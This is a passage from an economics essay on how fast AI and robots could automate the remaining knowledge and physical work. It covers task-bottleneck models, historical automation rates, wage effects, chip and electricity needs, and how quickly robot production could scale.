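Making the second half of knowledge work free adds more to output than the first for every σ in the table. Once the first half is free, the rest takes up a fifth of all spending instead of a sixth, so making it free removes a larger share of what limits output. Making physical work free as well would add even more. With σ = 0.5, making all labour free would triple output, which is twice the output from making only knowledge work free.

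These figures are conservative in one respect, because they hold the amount of every other task fixed and so leave out what displaced knowledge workers could produce in other jobs. But they also treat AI as free and unlimited, which it isn't.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The results depend heavily on σ, and nobody has measured it directly for the tasks that AI might take over. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which they infer from estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Those estimates should be higher than σ because they include two responses to rising wages. A firm can buy relatively more of the tasks machines already do, which is the response σ measures, but it can also hand some of its workers' tasks to machines. One literature review argues for an average of 0.3, while newer studies find 0.4 to 0.7. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023)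 cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States.

Spending on computers also suggests that σ is below one. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are now used almost everywhere. Yet computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, firms would have shifted enough work to cheap computing to raise its share.

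Some of this evidence may understate how far an economy can adapt over time, because firms can redesign products to need less of a scarce task. For example, a furniture maker that sells flat-pack wardrobes needs fewer carpenters, even though carpentry hasn't been automated. Free knowledge work would also be a much larger change than any in the data. A σ of 0.3 to 0.5 seems reasonable for the first few years after the halfway point, but it could be higher over several decades.

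### Slow growth does not mean slow automation

If AI takes over the entire second half of knowledge work in five years and σ is 0.3, output rises by 10%, or about 1.9% a year on top of normal growth. Economic statistics would show good growth, even though almost every office job had disappeared. The same 10% spread over 20 years would be hard to notice. A modest rise in GDP is therefore weak evidence that the remaining tasks are slow to automate.

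GDP can also lag behind automation because of when firms automate. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch a task from workers to machines when both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. Output rises later because the machines keep getting cheaper or better at the task, which the workers would not have done. AI might arrive less smoothly. If a new model suddenly did a task at a hundredth of a worker's cost, output would rise at once.

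Bottlenecks can still slow automation by limiting the money available for it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research and investment each take a fixed fraction of output. If free AI for half of knowledge work raises output by 20%, the budgets for automating the rest also rise by only 20%. At σ = 0.75, output and these budgets would rise by 73%. In practice, investors fund AI partly because they expect future profits, so today's output limits them less than the model implies. Epoch AI's GATE model is more realistic on this point because its investors look ahead.

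But higher prices for human tasks also raise the reward for automating them. Before automation, the second half of knowledge work costs a sixth of GDP. If σ is 0.5 and the first half becomes free, the second half costs a fifth of a GDP that is 20% larger, or 24% of the original GDP. Automating it would therefore replace 44% more spending than before. The benefit to the whole economy grows even faster towards the end. Making the first tenth of all tasks free raises output by 11%, but once 80% are free, making the next tenth free doubles output.

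A developer would not receive all of this money. If competitors soon sell a similar system, the price falls and customers get most of the benefit. The reward also speeds up automation only where money can remove the obstacle. Developers can pay nurses to wear cameras and so produce training data, but they can't shorten a two-year trial. Care and teaching have been getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods for decades, and their cost alone has not led to their automation.

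*Data-Driven Automation*, the model in which each task produces its own training data, shows that strong bottlenecks are compatible with full automation. Farboodi and colleagues prove that if tasks are complements, the share that machines do only rises and approaches 100%. Machines improve at the next task quickly enough for firms to keep automating, and capital's share of income grows. The pace still depends on the returns to data, so we can infer little from the production formula alone about how long the second half of automation would take.

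### Seventy years of automation in the United States

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past, with estimates for the US private business sector.

| Year | Tasks done by machines | Tasks done by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% |

The share of tasks left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year, halving about every 40 years. By this count, machines were doing half of all tasks by the late 1960s, and more than half a century later people still did a fifth. At the same rate, machines would do 90% of tasks around 2060 and 99% nearly two centuries from now.

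These percentages count all tasks equally and include everything that machines have taken over on farms and in factories, so they are not shares of today's knowledge work. They also cover only tasks that existed throughout the period, so they can't show people moving into new kinds of work. New methods count as better ways of doing old tasks, so "till the soil" is one task whether a person uses a hoe or a tractor steered by satellite.

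Jones and Tonetti conclude that automating more tasks was essential to growth. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth (growth in output that more capital and labour do not explain) up to 2023. Better machines would have helped less and less, because output would have depended on the two thirds of tasks that people still did.

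The weakest part is how Jones and Tonetti measured automation. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list important tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. The published instructions for the car industry still mention "the fraction of farms" that automated a task, apparently a leftover from the agricultural version. The estimates have no error margins yet, though Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times.

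They also tested what happens if the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate. The minimum lead of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and in the software industry it becomes negative. Automation may well have been slow and steady, but the claim that it produced most productivity growth depends on ChatGPT's estimates being roughly correct.

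### What the past implies for the future

Jones and Tonetti then use these estimates to simulate the future. In the simulation, higher output funds more research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output again. The long-run result depends on whether machines eventually do every task.

| What happens to the last tasks | Growth in the long run | Income in the long run |
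|---|---|---|
| People always do some of them | Falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year | All goes to labour |
| Machines do ever more of them but never all | Keeps rising for many decades | Capital's share stays at about 36% |
| Machines do all of them by some date | Explodes | All goes to capital |

If people always do 5% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, unlimited machine work on the other 95% raises output only about 3.6-fold. All income then goes to the 5% of tasks that people still do.

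The speed depends on how quickly machines improve. If they continue to improve as they have in private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth, and growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. The three cases in the table are almost identical for the next 75 years, so for most of this century nobody could tell from economic growth whether machines will eventually do everything.

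A faster simulation assumes that all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. The infinity again means only that the model no longer describes a real economy. Even at this pace, automating the last fifth of tasks takes several decades.

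Jones and Tonetti give a rough test for whether growth explodes. They divide the automation rate by 1 − σ, add the rate at which people improve, and divide the total by the rate of economic growth. Growth explodes if the result is clearly above one. The result is about 1 for private business, from (0.5% + 1.7% / 0.7) / 3%, and about 2 for the computer industry, where machines take over 4% of the remaining tasks each year. Weakening the bottlenecks by raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, with nothing else changed, would give 1.3 for private business. Their approximate timing formula would still put the explosion more than a century away. Faster automation brings it forward much more than weaker bottlenecks do.

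The numbers have changed with each version, as Jones and Tonetti warned. Their January 2026 draft put the income gain by 2060 at 19% instead of 13%, and called their use of ChatGPT the main weakness of the results. Charles Jones showed newer simulations in May in the slides for Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The slow case barely changed, but growth in the fast case now reaches 13%, in 2040 according to a critic of the paper. Jones still thinks the transformation will be gradual. He argues in the paper that growth can accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks.

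### Whether past rates still apply

The critic's blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that AI became a general learner about a decade ago, when systems trained for one task gave way to ones whose skills carry over to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of an effect. On this view, σ stops mattering once people no longer do the bottleneck tasks, and something like energy is more likely to limit growth after that.

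This is a good objection for knowledge work, because past machines, unlike a general learner, had to take over tasks one type at a time. But the post gives little evidence for extending the argument to physical work. It predicts that robots will match people at general labour around 2030, largely because their software now learns well. It also predicts that AI will by then be more productive than people even at rewiring a renovated building, a job that Jones and Tonetti think people will do for decades.

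Computers and the internet also provide a partial test of whether a general technology speeds up automation. They spread to almost every industry after 1975, but the automation rate in private business stayed close to 2% a year and fell slightly after 2000, even though it rose substantially in the software industry. A technology can therefore transform its own sector without much effect on the average, at least for a few decades. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles competed in a 2005 race held by DARPA, a US military research agency.

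If half of knowledge work is automated quickly, the average rate of automation from 1950 to 2023 will be a poor guide to how long the remaining work will take to automate. Half of knowledge work is about 31% of all the work people do now. At the historical rate of 1.7% of the remaining work each year, machines would need more than 20 years to take that over, even if they took over nothing else. If they did it in four years, they would be automating about 9% of the remaining work each year, five times the historical rate. The old rate could return if the remaining tasks were much harder to automate, but the historical average is no evidence that they are.

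### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The 2030 scenarios published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026 use the same kind of production model with σ = 0.5. Korinek and colleagues specify what share of work AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces people instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks appear. They also assume that wages adjust slowly and that displaced workers find it hard to change occupations. The model then calculates the effects on output, pay and jobs.

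In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher. The researchers asked 10,980 US adults what they expect from AI, and the median answers imply an economy close to that scenario, with 4% fewer people in cognitive occupations. The survey measures public opinion and is not independent evidence about AI.

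In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI and grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The 32% gain is plausible because it falls between two estimates from the formula above. If cognitive workers earn 62.4% of all labour income, half of their work is about 19% of GDP, and making it free would raise output by 23% if displaced workers produced nothing elsewhere. If they all found equally productive work, the gain would be about 46%.

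Even the extreme case stops just before the halfway point. It covers very rapid automation of the first half and includes no estimate of how long the second half would take. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics, which would matter increasingly after that date.

AI also speeds up research in these scenarios, but this raises labour productivity by well under 1% in all three. The effect is small partly because physical tasks still limit research, and partly because a burst of research adds to the stock of ideas only slowly and 2030 is close. The model leaves out some of the ways research speeds up automation, so Korinek and colleagues think the estimate is probably a lower bound. The small effect is therefore only weak evidence against the rapid feedback in AI research described earlier.

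If firms can easily add chips and machines, most of the gains eventually go to workers, because firms compete for labour to use with the extra capital. Owners of capital collect more of the gains when it is scarce. Scarcity should also slow automation, since expensive chips make machines less likely to be cheaper than people. The model assumes that capital adjusts only partly by 2030.

Anthropic sells AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in people expecting AI to be important. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and states that the views are the authors' own. Charles Jones is an author of both this paper and *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, so the two are not independent confirmation that bottlenecks matter this much.

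### What the remaining human work pays

Wages for human tasks rise when other tasks become cheap, but only if displaced workers don't compete for the same jobs. Suppose capital, knowledge workers and physical workers each receive a third of income, σ is 0.5, and AI does first half and then all of knowledge work at no cost. The table shows wages and output relative to the start, with the capital stock fixed.

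| | Half of knowledge work free | All of it free |
|---|---|---|
| Output if displaced workers find no other work | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Wage in the remaining human jobs | 1.44 | 2.25 |
| Output if displaced workers move freely | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Wage in the remaining human jobs | 1.12 | 1.00 |

If software engineers can't become electricians, an electrician's pay more than doubles while the engineers earn nothing. If all the engineers can retrain and do the work equally well, wages rise by about 12% around the halfway point, then fall back to their starting level. By then output has doubled, but labour's share of income has fallen from two thirds to one third. The likely outcome is somewhere in between, and more capital would raise wages in both cases. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages for cognitive work in 2030 are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while other wages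 are 34% higher.

Wages can therefore rise during the first half of automation and fall during the second. A government that sees pay rising at the halfway point could wrongly conclude that workers will keep gaining.

The same can happen within a job. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do much more than read scans, and automating even 75% of a job's tasks can make the rest more valuable. When AI does all the tasks, as with a self-driving taxi, drivers' wages fall. Rising pay for the last quarter of a job also gives developers a stronger incentive to automate it, so high pay may not last.

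### Work an economy can leave undone

The models above treat every task as essential, so output would fall to zero if neither people nor machines did any one of them. This is a reasonable approximation for tasks like maintaining the power grid, but not for professional tennis. Pascual Restrepo's *We won't be missed*, a chapter on work and growth after AI can do everything, distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can leave undone.

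The difference becomes large as machines become more productive. Suppose people do work that earns 10% of all income, and machine output grows tenfold while human output stays the same. If human work is a bottleneck and σ is 0.5, total output grows 5.3-fold and people's share of income rises to 53%. If human work simply adds to machine output, total output grows 9.1-fold and people's share falls to about 1%.

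The share of tasks that machines do doesn't show whether the remaining tasks limit output. An economy that has automated 95% of tasks might have almost finished the transition if the rest are theatre and sport, or still be severely limited if the rest include repairing transformers. The important date for growth is when machines can do all bottleneck work, which may come long before the last job is automated. Workers in the remaining jobs will still be affected by when machines can do those jobs.

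People may keep doing some work even after machines can do all of it. Firms choose the cheaper of a person and a machine, so a person can keep a job by accepting a wage no higher than the machine's cost. If a computer and robot could replace a gardener for $4 an hour, and customers don't care who does the work, the gardener can't earn much more than $4. When chips are scarce and more valuable elsewhere, the machine costs more and the gardener can charge more. The definition of automatable work used here counts cost, so a fall in the gardener's wage might even make the work no longer automatable.

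Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades. Of these, caring for a confused patient at night and playing professional sport seem supplementary in this narrow economic sense, however much they matter to the people involved. Running a kindergarten is a bottleneck as long as the economy needs the parents' work, and less of one afterwards. Negotiating a business deal probably remains a bottleneck while people own the firms and want to approve what they sign. Rewiring a building is clearly a bottleneck, because data centres and robot factories need electricians.

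## Chips, power and robots

Once AI can do every knowledge job, companies will still need enough chips and electricity to run it, and shortages could delay the automation of knowledge work by a few years. Replacing electricians and nurses also takes robots, which manufacturers have barely begun to make. Building enough of them may take a decade even after they become good enough to do these jobs.

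### The wait for chips

If the world's computing power grows by the same factor every year, the time until there is enough of it is

years = ln(needed / installed) / ln(yearly growth factor).

For example, if AI needs 100 times the installed computing power, and the installed amount grows 2.5-fold a year, the wait is ln 100 / ln 2.5, or about five years. Even a tenfold underestimate of the amount needed would add only about two and a half years.

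The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes perhaps three to six months, so only 12 to 16 million were probably running. The total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. The unit compares chips by their specifications, but their actual performance can differ, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

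How many people's work these chips could do is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used to run its models in 2025, which could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers then depends on how many tokens make up a day's work, and two ways of estimating that give very different results:

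- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers.
- GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for eight hours of work. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. At 7 million, each H100-equivalent does the work of about 15 people. If companies worldwide used 44% of the 16 million H100-equivalents now running to serve their models, the share Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, they could run about 100 million digital workers.

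Two bloggers estimate far lower totals. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the worldwide number at 6.8 million, and Milkweed's *Compute as People* puts it at about 8 million. One of 01.me's three methods divides AI companies' revenue by the price of a digital employee, so it measures how much AI customers pay for, which may be much less than the chips could do.

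Other figures point to a higher total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that two recent types of Nvidia chip, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate 6 billion output tokens a second. This assumes the chips run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on requests of moderate length. Meta's employees recently used about a million output tokens a day each. If a million tokens could replace a day's work, those chips alone could do the work of about 500 million people. But Meta's employees were still working while they used those tokens, and Kimi K2.6 is weaker and cheaper to run than the best models.

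Milkweed counts roughly a billion knowledge workers worldwide. The table shows how long companies would need to build enough chips to replace all of these workers.

| Digital workers that existing chips could run | Increase needed | Years at threefold growth | Years at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 143-fold | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 million | 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 500 million | 2-fold | 0.6 | 1 |

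The last row also shows how long companies might need to get enough chips for the second half of knowledge work. If they already had enough to automate the first half, they would need twice as many to automate all of it, provided the harder tasks took no more computing power than the easier ones. At recent growth rates, doubling the number of chips would take less than a year. If each task in the second half needed ten times as much computing power, companies would need 11 times as many chips as for the first half, which would take 2.2 years if the number triples each year. If each task needed 100 times as much, it would take 4.2 years.

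Companies can also build data centres before AI can do the work. If the stock of chips tripled every year, it would be 81 times as large after four years. If AI became able to do all knowledge work in 2030, there might already be enough chips to run it, or nearly enough.

### Cheaper AI

The formula so far assumes that each task requires a fixed amount of computing power. If that amount falls by some factor every year, the annual growth factor for digital workers is multiplied by the same factor. For example, if the stock of chips triples each year while the computing power needed per task falls by two-thirds, the number of digital workers grows ninefold a year. Making up a 143-fold shortfall then takes 2.3 years instead of 4.5.

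Prices have been falling even faster. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the level. Milkweed gives the example of GPT-4-style models, whose price fell from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years.

The formula would give far too short a wait if we inserted these price drops directly. Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips, which the formula already counts in the growth of the stock. A small model can also match an older one on a test without matching it in varied work. And the cost of a given task starts to fall only after AI can do it. The last knowledge tasks to be automated will be among the most expensive to run because AI will have only just become able to do them. If AI first does a task at 100 times a worker's cost, and the cost then falls ninefold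 a year, AI becomes competitive after about two years.

Epoch AI estimates that token use grows about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens that chips can generate with a given model grows 3.4-fold. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Higher prices need not stop companies from automating work, since GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would have charged $50 to $100. But if the harder half of knowledge work takes many more tokens, a chip shortage could make people cheaper for some of it.

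### Money and electricity

The stock of chips can't triple every year for long. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 companies will be spending on AI chips and data centres at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June projection that investment by five of the largest companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Another analysis listed there, of Anthropic, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

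If spending stopped growing, the stock of AI chips would still increase, but more slowly. Suppose the stock triples in 2026, from 20 to 60 million H100-equivalents, and that spending then stays flat while chips give 30% more computing power per dollar each year. Companies would add 52 million in 2027, 68 million in 2028 and 88 million in 2029. The stock would take 5.4 years from the end of 2026 to grow tenfold, compared with 2.1 years if it kept tripling annually. How soon spending levels off could therefore matter as much as how much computing power each worker's job requires.

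*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* estimates how much electricity digital workers would use. It assumes that a day's work takes about 12 million tokens, including everything the AI system has to read, and that a million tokens cost about $1.40, so the day's tokens cost $17. About 60% of this pays for running the model, and electricity is 12% of that running cost, or $1.20. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, a day's work would use 20 kilowatt-hours.

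A billion digital workers with 250 working days a year would therefore use about 5,000 terawatt-hours, or 15% of the world's electricity. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI used about 0.5% in 2025, so this would be a thirtyfold increase. The world's electricity production has never risen by more than about 1,500 terawatt-hours in a year. Even if all of the growth went to AI, meeting this demand would take more than three years of record growth.

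The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The post's original assumption was 140 million tokens for a day's work, until a reader pointed out data on how much AI systems use in practice. Harder work might raise the number again. But if the energy needed per task halved three times, a billion digital workers would use only about 600 terawatt-hours.

Electricity is scarcer where data centres are built than the worldwide figures suggest. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but they cluster in a few places. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that grid connections are slow, so developers plan to burn gas on site, mainly in the United States. Many of these projects are still at an early stage, partly because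 the power demand of AI data centres swings quickly. Developers have also signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of power from small nuclear reactors.

The world's AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, according to Stanford figures in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026). A supply of 5,000 terawatt-hours a year is equivalent to 570 gigawatts of continuous power, about 19 times that capacity. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If total capacity grew as quickly, it would reach 570 gigawatts in three and a half years. It will probably grow more slowly, because developers build their largest sites where power is easiest to get.

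### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, Hans Moravec pointed out that much of what people find difficult, such as logic, takes little computing power, while things people do without effort, such as seeing, walking and picking things up, take a great deal. The usual explanation for this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, is that perception and movement evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while people have done algebra for only a few thousand.

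Robots have improved, but the pattern still holds. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) observes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Engineers train them on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but programmers had to specify every movement in advance. Folding a towel is an advance because the towel never lies in quite the same position twice.

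Binder does not report how often these robots succeed or how well they work in an unfamiliar home. Both matter a lot to an employer, and a video of one successful attempt does not show how reliable a robot is. If a robot handles 200 objects in a shift and succeeds with each 99% of the time, it makes about two mistakes per shift and gets through only 13% of shifts without one. At 99.9%, it gets through 82% of shifts without a mistake.

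Companies' purchases are better evidence of what robots can do. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which could do little useful work. Buyers wanted them mainly for research or marketing. Manufacturers also made about 81,000 four-legged robots, largely for inspection, security and surveillance. Those jobs require walking around and looking at things but rarely handling them. Meanwhile, AI had caught up with experts on many office tasks.

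Binder nevertheless expects physical work to be automated soon after knowledge work. AI that could do every remote job would have to design machines and animate moving bodies, so it would already understand space, force and motion. It would also have adequate machines to control, because existing ones can do skilled work when a person operates them. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used remote-controlled machines to build underwater and perform surgery.

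This is good evidence that robots don't need a perfect copy of the human hand. It doesn't show that existing machines could do all physical work, because people chose jobs that suited the machines. Nobody has rewired an old house by remote control, for example. Few jobs that can be done remotely depend on touch, so AI might learn all of them without learning how tightly to hold an egg. Automation of physical work will probably lag behind that of knowledge work for some time, though AI systems that had automated AI research could help close the gap.

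### When people keep the physical jobs

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, examines what happens if the gap never closes. Restrepo's model assumes that AI can do any work, given enough computing power. Bara lets the required amount differ between cognitive and physical tasks. The amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q / α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power that firms devote to the task, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of labour. If computing power can never exceed some maximum, Q_max, people keep doing an essential physical task as long as

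α × L > Q_max,

where L is the labour the task uses in the long run. In other words, people stay if all the chips in the world could not replace them. If computing power can grow without limit, they stay only if α is infinite, so that no amount of it would be enough.

Bara shows that labour can then keep a constant share of income, even while AI does all cognitive work. The share is 50% in his example, where cognitive and physical work are equally important. This result assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. If the elasticity is lower, as most of the evidence suggests, labour's share rises towards 100%.

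α is probably finite for any task that people already do, because the human brain controls a body with limited computing power. People might keep doing a task for other reasons, such as a lack of suitable robot hands, but Bara's condition concerns only computing power.

With finite costs, Bara calculates that AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The second figure depends on a unit error. He cites an estimate that the world's AI chips perform about 10^22 operations a second, then uses the same number for a whole year. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the yearly total should be about 3 × 10^29. Correcting this cuts the wait for physical work to about six years, even though Bara assumes that computing power grows by only 22% a year.

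His example also includes only a billion hours of labour a year, the work of half a million people. For a billion physical workers, the shortfall in computing power would be about 6,000-fold at his figure of 10^21 operations per hour of work. If computing power tripled every year, closing that gap would take eight years. Bara's range for controlling a robot is 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and at the lower end closing the gap would take about three years. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to keep people in physical jobs for many decades, unless the stock of chips soon stops growing.

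### A billion robots

Robots take longer to accumulate than chips because manufacturers start from so few. If output doubles each period, the total number built after *n* periods is

first period's output × (2^n − 1).

If manufacturers build one million robots in the first year and double their output every year, they will have built 1,023 million after ten years. If they build 500,000 in the first six months and double their output every six months, they will reach that total after 5.5 years. The table also shows other starting points.

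| Yearly output at the start | Years to a billion robots, output doubling yearly | Years to a billion, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (humanoids in 2025) | 16 | 8.5 |
| 1 million | 10 | 5.5 |
| 10 million | 6.7 | 3.8 |

Most of those 16,000 humanoids could do little useful work, so the starting number of capable robots is lower still. Output of humanoids has recently doubled every six months, but going from a few hundred to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Output of four-legged robots has doubled every ten months. Output of industrial arms, which is about 570,000 a year, has taken eight years to double.

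A billion robots is also only a rough target. Billions of people do physical work, but a robot that works around the clock could cover about four 40-hour weeks. Replacing a billion workers might therefore take 250 million robots, which is two fewer doublings. This helps in a warehouse with night shifts but not in a restaurant kitchen, where all the robots are needed at dinner time.

Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They first look at earlier emergencies. When the United States entered the Second World War, yearly growth in its fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and in its tank production from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold. Synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry, despite nearly unlimited government money. In the cases most comparable to robots, demand multiplied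 the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase for humanoids would bring output to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Counting factories and parts gives somewhat lower figures. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 construction workers to build them, and up to 120,000 people to operate them.

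Cameras and batteries for robots are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs, and suppliers make about three million a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if no other machines used them. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and suppliers might increase output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand were high enough. Hands with many joints would need far more reducers; Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand.

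Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. If production then kept doubling every six to twelve months, the world would have a billion robots seven to twelve years after they became capable. The later doublings would be hard to achieve. With yearly doubling, manufacturers would have to make about 500 million robots in the final year, several times the number of cars they make today, in about 1,000 factories the size of the one in Texas.

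### Robots that build robots

These estimates assume that people run the factories. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, discusses an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots make physical production grow ever faster. In the first of three phases, AI directs human workers. An office worker who has lost her job could assemble gearboxes while an AI system explains each step through an earpiece. In the second phase, robots build factories and more robots without human help. The third depends on machines that assemble products atom by atom.

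Having AI direct workers would help most with the shortage of trained people in the first few years. AI could also find suppliers, plan construction and design robots that need fewer scarce parts. But concrete would still take time to harden, and a gear supplier couldn't double its output until it got more grinding machines.

Binder estimates how fast the second phase could go, using US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment each one has. If a group of factories can produce a complete copy of itself in a year, including its robots and power plants, and it reinvests everything, output doubles every year. Binder finds that the whole US industrial economy could grow at roughly this rate if it no longer needed workers, or double in well under two years if construction takes time. Today most output goes to consumption,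 because additional factories would have nobody to staff them.

The result is not very sensitive to the price of robots and chips, which make up a small fraction of output. If the economy reinvested half of its output and consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. Mining is about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would slow growth only slightly. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

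Binder's growth rate applies to an economy that already has its robots. If AI this capable arrived today, he thinks total production would take several years to double, because machine tools would be scarce at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot output would reach tens of millions within a few years, similar to the upper estimates from wartime production. The first few years after robots become capable would therefore look much the same with or without an industrial explosion. The two cases would differ later, because robots could keep the doublings going long after human factory workers had become scarce.

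Some people in this debate think much faster growth is possible. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case that an economy could double every week. Growth that fast would require technology far beyond that of existing factories, so today's production data can't show whether or when it is possible.

An industrial explosion could also happen without the automation of all work. Binder notes that his growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters, because the industrial sector consists mostly of construction, machining and assembly. People could even keep doing some industrial tasks. If they still had to do one task in 20, and the workers displaced from the other 19 could learn it, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. Growth of that size is more than four doublings, which would give engineers at least four years to automate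 the last task.

### Testing, permission and cheap labour

Robots work near people, so their owners have to know how often they cause accidents. To be 95% confident that a robot causes fewer than one serious accident per million hours, a manufacturer needs about three million hours of operation without a serious accident. Ten robots working around the clock would need 34 years to reach that total, and a thousand would need four months. Testing therefore delays the first robots of a kind much more than later ones, although a major change to the software may require repeating the tests.

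Governments can ban robots even after manufacturers have tested them. Binder doubts that bans would stop an industrial explosion, because factories would move to states or countries that allowed robots, and rivals would fear falling behind. This is plausible for goods that can be shipped, but less so for services that must be provided where the customer is. A hospital in Ohio can buy robot-made beds from abroad, but if Ohio bans robot nurses, people will still have to turn patients in bed.

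Even where robots are legal, whether they save money depends on what human workers cost. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If the robot is needed only 40 hours a week, this takes about six months. Where a worker costs $2 an hour, the robot needs 15,000 hours, which is 21 months of continuous work or more than seven years of 40-hour weeks. Many robots would wear out before then. These figures leave out repairs, electricity and the chips that control the robot.

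Low wages could therefore keep people doing physical work in poorer countries long after robots do it in richer ones. Wages might fall in rich countries too if displaced office workers competed for physical jobs. But robot prices can fall much faster than wages usually change. Chinese manufacturers already sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does, with basic models at around $1,600. If the price of Binder's robot fell by 90%, the robot would pay for itself in about two months of continuous work, even if it replaced a worker who costs $2 an hour.

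## From what AI can do to what it is used for

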